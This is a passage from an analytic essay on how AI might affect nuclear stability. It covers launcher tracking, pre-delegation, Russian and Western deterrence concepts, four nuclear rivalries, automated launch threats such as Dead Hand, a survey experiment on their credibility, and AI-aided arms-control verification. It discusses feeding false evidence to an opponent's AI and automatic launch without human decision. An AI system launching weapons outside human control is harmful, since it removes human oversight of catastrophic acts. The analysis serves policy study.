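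Geist and Lohn had reached a similar view in 2018. They wrote that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that already does. States would not fear a tracker that obviously failed, and they would replace their mobile launchers with something else if it obviously worked. With a tracker somewhere in between, neither side would be sure whether it worked.

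Their model of an attack on mobile launchers shows how the guessing could escalate. To use few weapons, an attacker must fire from close by, which gives the launcher little time to move. Three powerful submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight could cover one launcher, as could one or two cruise missiles fired from nearby. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might work, and a threat to use those is easier to believe. But the launchers' owner would see the attacking forces gather around its borders and might decide to fire before it lost its weapons. The attacker would also be under pressure to act, because its opportunity would last only minutes.

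Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers, and verify that they do. Ships and aircraft are much easier to monitor than software, so neither side would have to believe the other's claims about its AI.

Confidence in deception can strengthen or weaken stability. A state that is sure it can fool an enemy's tracking software may again trust its own forces to survive an attack, but if it is sure it can fool the enemy's warning software, it may think a surprise attack would succeed.

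### Looser control and larger arsenals

Most of this reasoning comes from expert workshops and models, because no crisis between nuclear powers is known to have involved AI tracking. Russia's behaviour gives it some support. In 2015 Russian television showed a slide describing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a very large nuclear warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a way to guarantee retaliation despite American missile defences and improved targeting, though Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. Geist and Lohn add that Russian military writers took seriously the possibility that the United States would use AI to find Russia's missiles. But missile defences and accurate warheads already gave Russia reason to worry, so Status-6 is weak evidence of what AI alone would cause.

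States with small arsenals may find it cheaper to change how they handle the weapons they have. Loss and Johnson mention pre-delegation, which lets field commanders fire without a further order from the top. Killing the leadership is then less likely to prevent retaliation, but more people can make a fatal mistake. As an illustration, if one leader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch in a crisis, and a government gives the same authority to 50 equally reliable commanders who decide independently, the chance of at least one wrongful launch rises to about 5 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances.

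Loss and Johnson's other example is keeping warheads with missile units instead of in separate stores. The missiles are then ready sooner, and an attacker cannot disarm them by destroying the stores. But a rival can no longer see that the warheads are in storage, which was a useful sign of peaceful intentions.

A threatened state can also build more weapons, but in the crisis model this may not make a first strike less tempting. If damage is proportional to the number of launchers, N, and a first strike destroys each launcher with probability p, then D2 is N and D1 is (1 − p) × N. N cancels out, so the leader prefers to strike whenever q is greater than 1 − p, however large the arsenal. More launchers do reduce the temptation if the original force could already destroy nearly everything of value. Suppose AI has raised p to 0.95 and the threatened state doubles its force from 100 launchers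 to 200. D1 returns to 10, while D2 stays near 100 because there is little left to destroy, so the threshold goes back up to about 10 percent.

China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). If every warhead could reach the United States and an American first strike missed 5 percent of them, 30 would survive today and 75 in 2035. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, it could engage 16, leaving 14 facing no interceptors today and 59 in 2035. The buildup would make sense as insurance against AI, but also as a response to missile defence alone.

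In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) fears that AI will intensify the arms race because each side will treat the other's defensive projects as threats. She finds this attitude in Russian official statements. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and in February 2024 he approved a new national AI strategy running to 2030. Russian officials describe Western military AI as a danger and stress the need to catch up, as Soviet leaders once did with nuclear weapons. Speeches are weak evidence of what a military has bought, but rivals have little other evidence. They can count missile silos from space, but they cannot tell whether a data centre is running software for logistics or for finding launchers. Meanwhile, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired.

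### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that a state's use of AI in its nuclear forces will depend mainly on how confident it is of being able to retaliate. A state with a secure second-strike force gains little from a warning or launch system that is faster but less reliable, while one that expects to lose its leaders or weapons in the first minutes of a war may accept the risk. He thinks North Korea, or even Pakistan, might therefore be more tempted by automation than the United States. He offers this as a prediction because there is hardly any evidence yet.

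If he is right, a state that uses AI to search for a rival's launchers may become less safe, even if it never intends to attack. The search makes the rival less confident that it could retaliate, and so more likely to automate its warning or launch procedures. Errors in the rival's software then endanger both countries.

Russia does not fit the theory easily. It has one of the two largest arsenals, yet it has pursued uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Status-6, now called Poseidon, which might have to operate for long periods without human control. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it means that researchers cannot judge how secure a state feels from the size of its arsenal. To test the theory, they would need to measure that sense of security before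 seeing what the state automates.

Horowitz also expects trust in AI to change over time. People tend to overrate a new technology at first, underrate it after some disappointments, and judge it about right once they have enough experience. As an example of underrating, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. An officer who overrates warning software may believe a false alarm, while one who underrates it may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Officers see so few serious nuclear warnings that they could take a very long time to learn how much to trust the software.

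AI could make leaders less confident even if it doesn't affect nuclear forces. If it speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it has had time to think, and may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning. But Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans have always had to allow for a conventional war going badly.

### Different ideas of deterrence

Governments with different ideas of deterrence can interpret the same event differently. Zatsepina explains that the English word "deterrence" suggests fear of what an opponent will do in response. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" and includes early, active steps to hold an opponent back. These may involve conventional missiles, diplomacy and information operations as well as nuclear weapons. A 2024 Russian policy document also favors keeping opponents uncertain about the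 scale, time and place of retaliation.

Suppose Russia sends mobile launchers out of their garrisons and issues a vague threat, hoping to stop a crisis from growing. A Western model might have learned from its designers' simulations that states disperse launchers only when they expect to fight. It would count the launchers correctly but still classify the move as preparation for an attack. Zatsepina worries that AI would make such misreadings more dangerous because it would work quickly and its assumptions would be hidden.

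Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased assessments contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

Russian military thinkers have developed the idea of reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent sees so that the opponent chooses, by its own reasoning, what Russia wants. If Russia understood how an opponent's AI reached its conclusions, it would know what false evidence to supply.

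Russian sources contain more about AI's intended role than about any existing system. In 2021, experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre wrote that AI should "definitely" help to analyse the situation when leaders consider using strategic nuclear forces, but that officials should make the final decision. In 2022, Putin called for AI at every level of military decision making.

Zatsepina does not claim to know what Russia has built. Her evidence shows that ideas of deterrence differ, but not that AI makes the differences worse. Human analysts also misread foreign doctrine. She cites Western analysts who assumed that Russia planned to exploit an American shortage of low-yield nuclear weapons, although Russian doctrine contains no such plan. Software might help if its designers made it interpret each event under several theories of Russian behaviour and show leaders where the interpretations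 differed.

### Four rivalries compared

How much an imperfect AI matters depends on how many weapons an attacker has to find and how much time each side has. The figures below for India, Pakistan and North Korea are rough because those governments do not publish totals.

| Rivalry | Nuclear warheads | Forces that rely on hiding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Thousands each | Submarines on both sides, Russian mobile launchers | About 30 minutes' flight for a land-based missile |
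| United States and China | Thousands against roughly 600 | Submarines on both sides, Chinese mobile launchers | About 30 minutes' flight for a land-based missile |
| India and Pakistan | About 200 or fewer each | Mobile launchers on both sides, Indian submarines | About 7 minutes' flight between the capitals |
| United States and North Korea | Thousands against several dozen | North Korean mobile launchers, some in tunnels | Under 15 minutes' notice of a North Korean launch (2018) |

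Imperfect image recognition poses the least danger to the United States and Russia. A strike that missed 1 percent of the roughly 1,750 American warheads deployed in 2019 would leave 17 or 18. Warning errors are more dangerous for both countries, because each can launch large numbers of missiles within minutes. Zatsepina notes that Russia's 2020 policy document on nuclear deterrence emphasised early warning and command.

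China's smaller arsenal makes its deterrent more sensitive to improvements in tracking, though less so as the arsenal grows. China has also long relied on uncertainty about how many weapons it has and where they are. AI could weaken China's deterrent by reducing that uncertainty, well before it can locate every launcher.

The main problem for India and Pakistan is distance. For a missile that takes the most efficient path over a short range R, the flight time is approximately:

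T = √(2R/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and the formula ignores air resistance, the Earth's curvature and the time the engine burns. New Delhi and Islamabad are roughly 700 kilometres apart, which gives a flight time of a little over six minutes, or about seven with the engine burn. Forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out a launch order, so a government could hardly launch before the missile landed, even if software recognised it instantly. AI can do little to improve warning in this case unless it detects preparations before the launch.

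The short distance also helps an attacker. In the earlier illustration, the attacker needed seven warheads to cover the road a launcher could reach during a 30-minute flight. During a seven-minute flight, the launcher gets less than 5 kilometres away, and two warheads are enough. An AI that finds a launcher only occasionally is therefore more useful to India or Pakistan than to a distant power. So Pakistan, which Horowitz thinks may be tempted by automation, has reason to worry about Indian tracking even if it is far from perfect.

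North Korea has the fewest weapons to find, and the United States has the most resources for finding them. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* reported in 2018 that General Paul Selva, then the second-highest American officer, said the United States would have less than 15 minutes' warning before a North Korean launch. The figure is old, but it shows how little time the United States would have to find a launcher, confirm what it was and stop it from firing. American leaders might therefore feel pressure to attack before they are sure a launch is coming. North Korea's leaders know this and have their own reason to fire early. They might be reassured a little that Iran kept a third or more of its launchers through two weeks of bombing, but Iran started with far more launchers than North Korea has.

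These rivalries also affect one another. Geist and Lohn point out that Russia and China fear that technology developed to track a small power's launchers will eventually be good enough to threaten theirs. The United States may see a system as protection against North Korea, while China sees it as an early version of one that would target Chinese missiles.

### Threats carried out by computer

Some states might find unreliability useful. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a nuclear threat can work even if carrying it out would be suicidal, as long as it creates a real risk that the crisis will escalate out of control. He compared this to a climber who gets his way by moving closer to the edge of a cliff while roped to another climber. A leader could create such a risk by letting a computer launch nuclear weapons if an opponent crosses a stated line, because the leader could not then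 back down at the last moment.

The Soviet Union built something close to this for retaliation, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. It would look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but apparently rejected it.

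Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automatic launch would make an aggressive threat more effective. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on Russian forces there, then a second version in which he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. About half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, while the rest read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

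The explicit nuclear threats worked better than the vague one. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 percent. People also put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, on average, when a computer would decide. About 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the threat that left the decision to Putin.

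In their first study, Schwartz and Horowitz used unusually strong wording, telling people outright that a computer rather than Putin would decide. They removed this wording from a second study of about 1,060 adults and a third of 117 members of Parliament. In all three studies they found at least some evidence that automation made threats more credible or more effective, but they called the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In their 2026 article, they state the result more firmly.

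A real government would also face doubts that the participants did not. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, Russia could be bluffing or could have kept a secret way to stop the launch.

A threat also works only if giving in makes the target safer. Suppose the target thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a nuclear launch if it resists and a 5 percent chance of an accidental one if it gives in. Giving in reduces the risk by 35 percentage points. If automation raises the two figures to 50 and 25 percent, giving in reduces the risk by only 25 points, so the target has less reason to give in even though the threat is more frightening. The British public thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not, so an automated threat might work better on politicians than on voters.

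Explicit nuclear threats also harmed Russia's interests by making the public see it as more dangerous, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. Automation did not significantly add to these effects. Some governments may also see no need for such threats. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a mainstream Chinese view that Russia's mostly vague nuclear signals have successfully limited Western involvement in Ukraine. This suggests that Chinese strategists might expect little benefit from automating a threat.

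### Better warning and verification

AI could also make first strikes less tempting by improving early warning, as Loss and Johnson suggested. In the crisis model, reliable warning keeps q low when no attack is coming, so both sides can wait. Geist and Lohn add that better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Allies might then feel safe with a smaller American arsenal protecting them, and the smaller arsenal would reassure American adversaries.

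*Can AI Be Trusted to Support Nuclear Deterrence?* also describes how AI could weaken stability. If only one side had better intelligence, the other would feel more exposed. A state that believed it could predict its opponent's reactions might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Sharing the software that advises leaders on escalation, the paper's boldest proposal, could prevent misunderstandings, but it would also show an opponent exactly how far it could go without provoking a response.

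Zatsepina doubts that such benefits will appear in practice, because they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. Her objection is convincing for shared systems but less so for a state's own warning system, since a government can reduce its false alarms without its rivals' help or trust.

The most promising use may be checking compliance with arms control agreements, because a verification system does not have to find everything. Suppose a treaty limits mobile launchers and a state secretly deploys 20 more than it allows. If software has only a 20 percent chance of finding each one, and the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding at least one is:

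1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

The chance of finding all 20 is practically zero, so the software would be useless for a disarming strike, but it would be very good at exposing a large violation. It would be worse at this if one kind of camouflage hid all 20 or if the state added only one or two, though a violation that small would seldom matter between large arsenals. It would also produce false positives, but inspectors could spend weeks checking them, whereas a warning officer has minutes.

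A verification system still collects information that could help an attacker. States could reduce this danger by releasing images only after a delay. A picture taken yesterday is good evidence of how many launchers a country has, but they could be hundreds of kilometres away by now. A small nuclear power might refuse even delayed release, because uncertainty about the size of its arsenal helps protect it.

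Horowitz proposes more modest agreements, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union made to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. Governments could share information about autonomous military systems and tell each other quickly when one malfunctions. They could also extend the existing pledges of human control to rule out automatic launch. He expects the states least confident of their second-strike forces to be the least willing to sign, since they may see automatic retaliation as their best protection against a first strike that kills their leaders.
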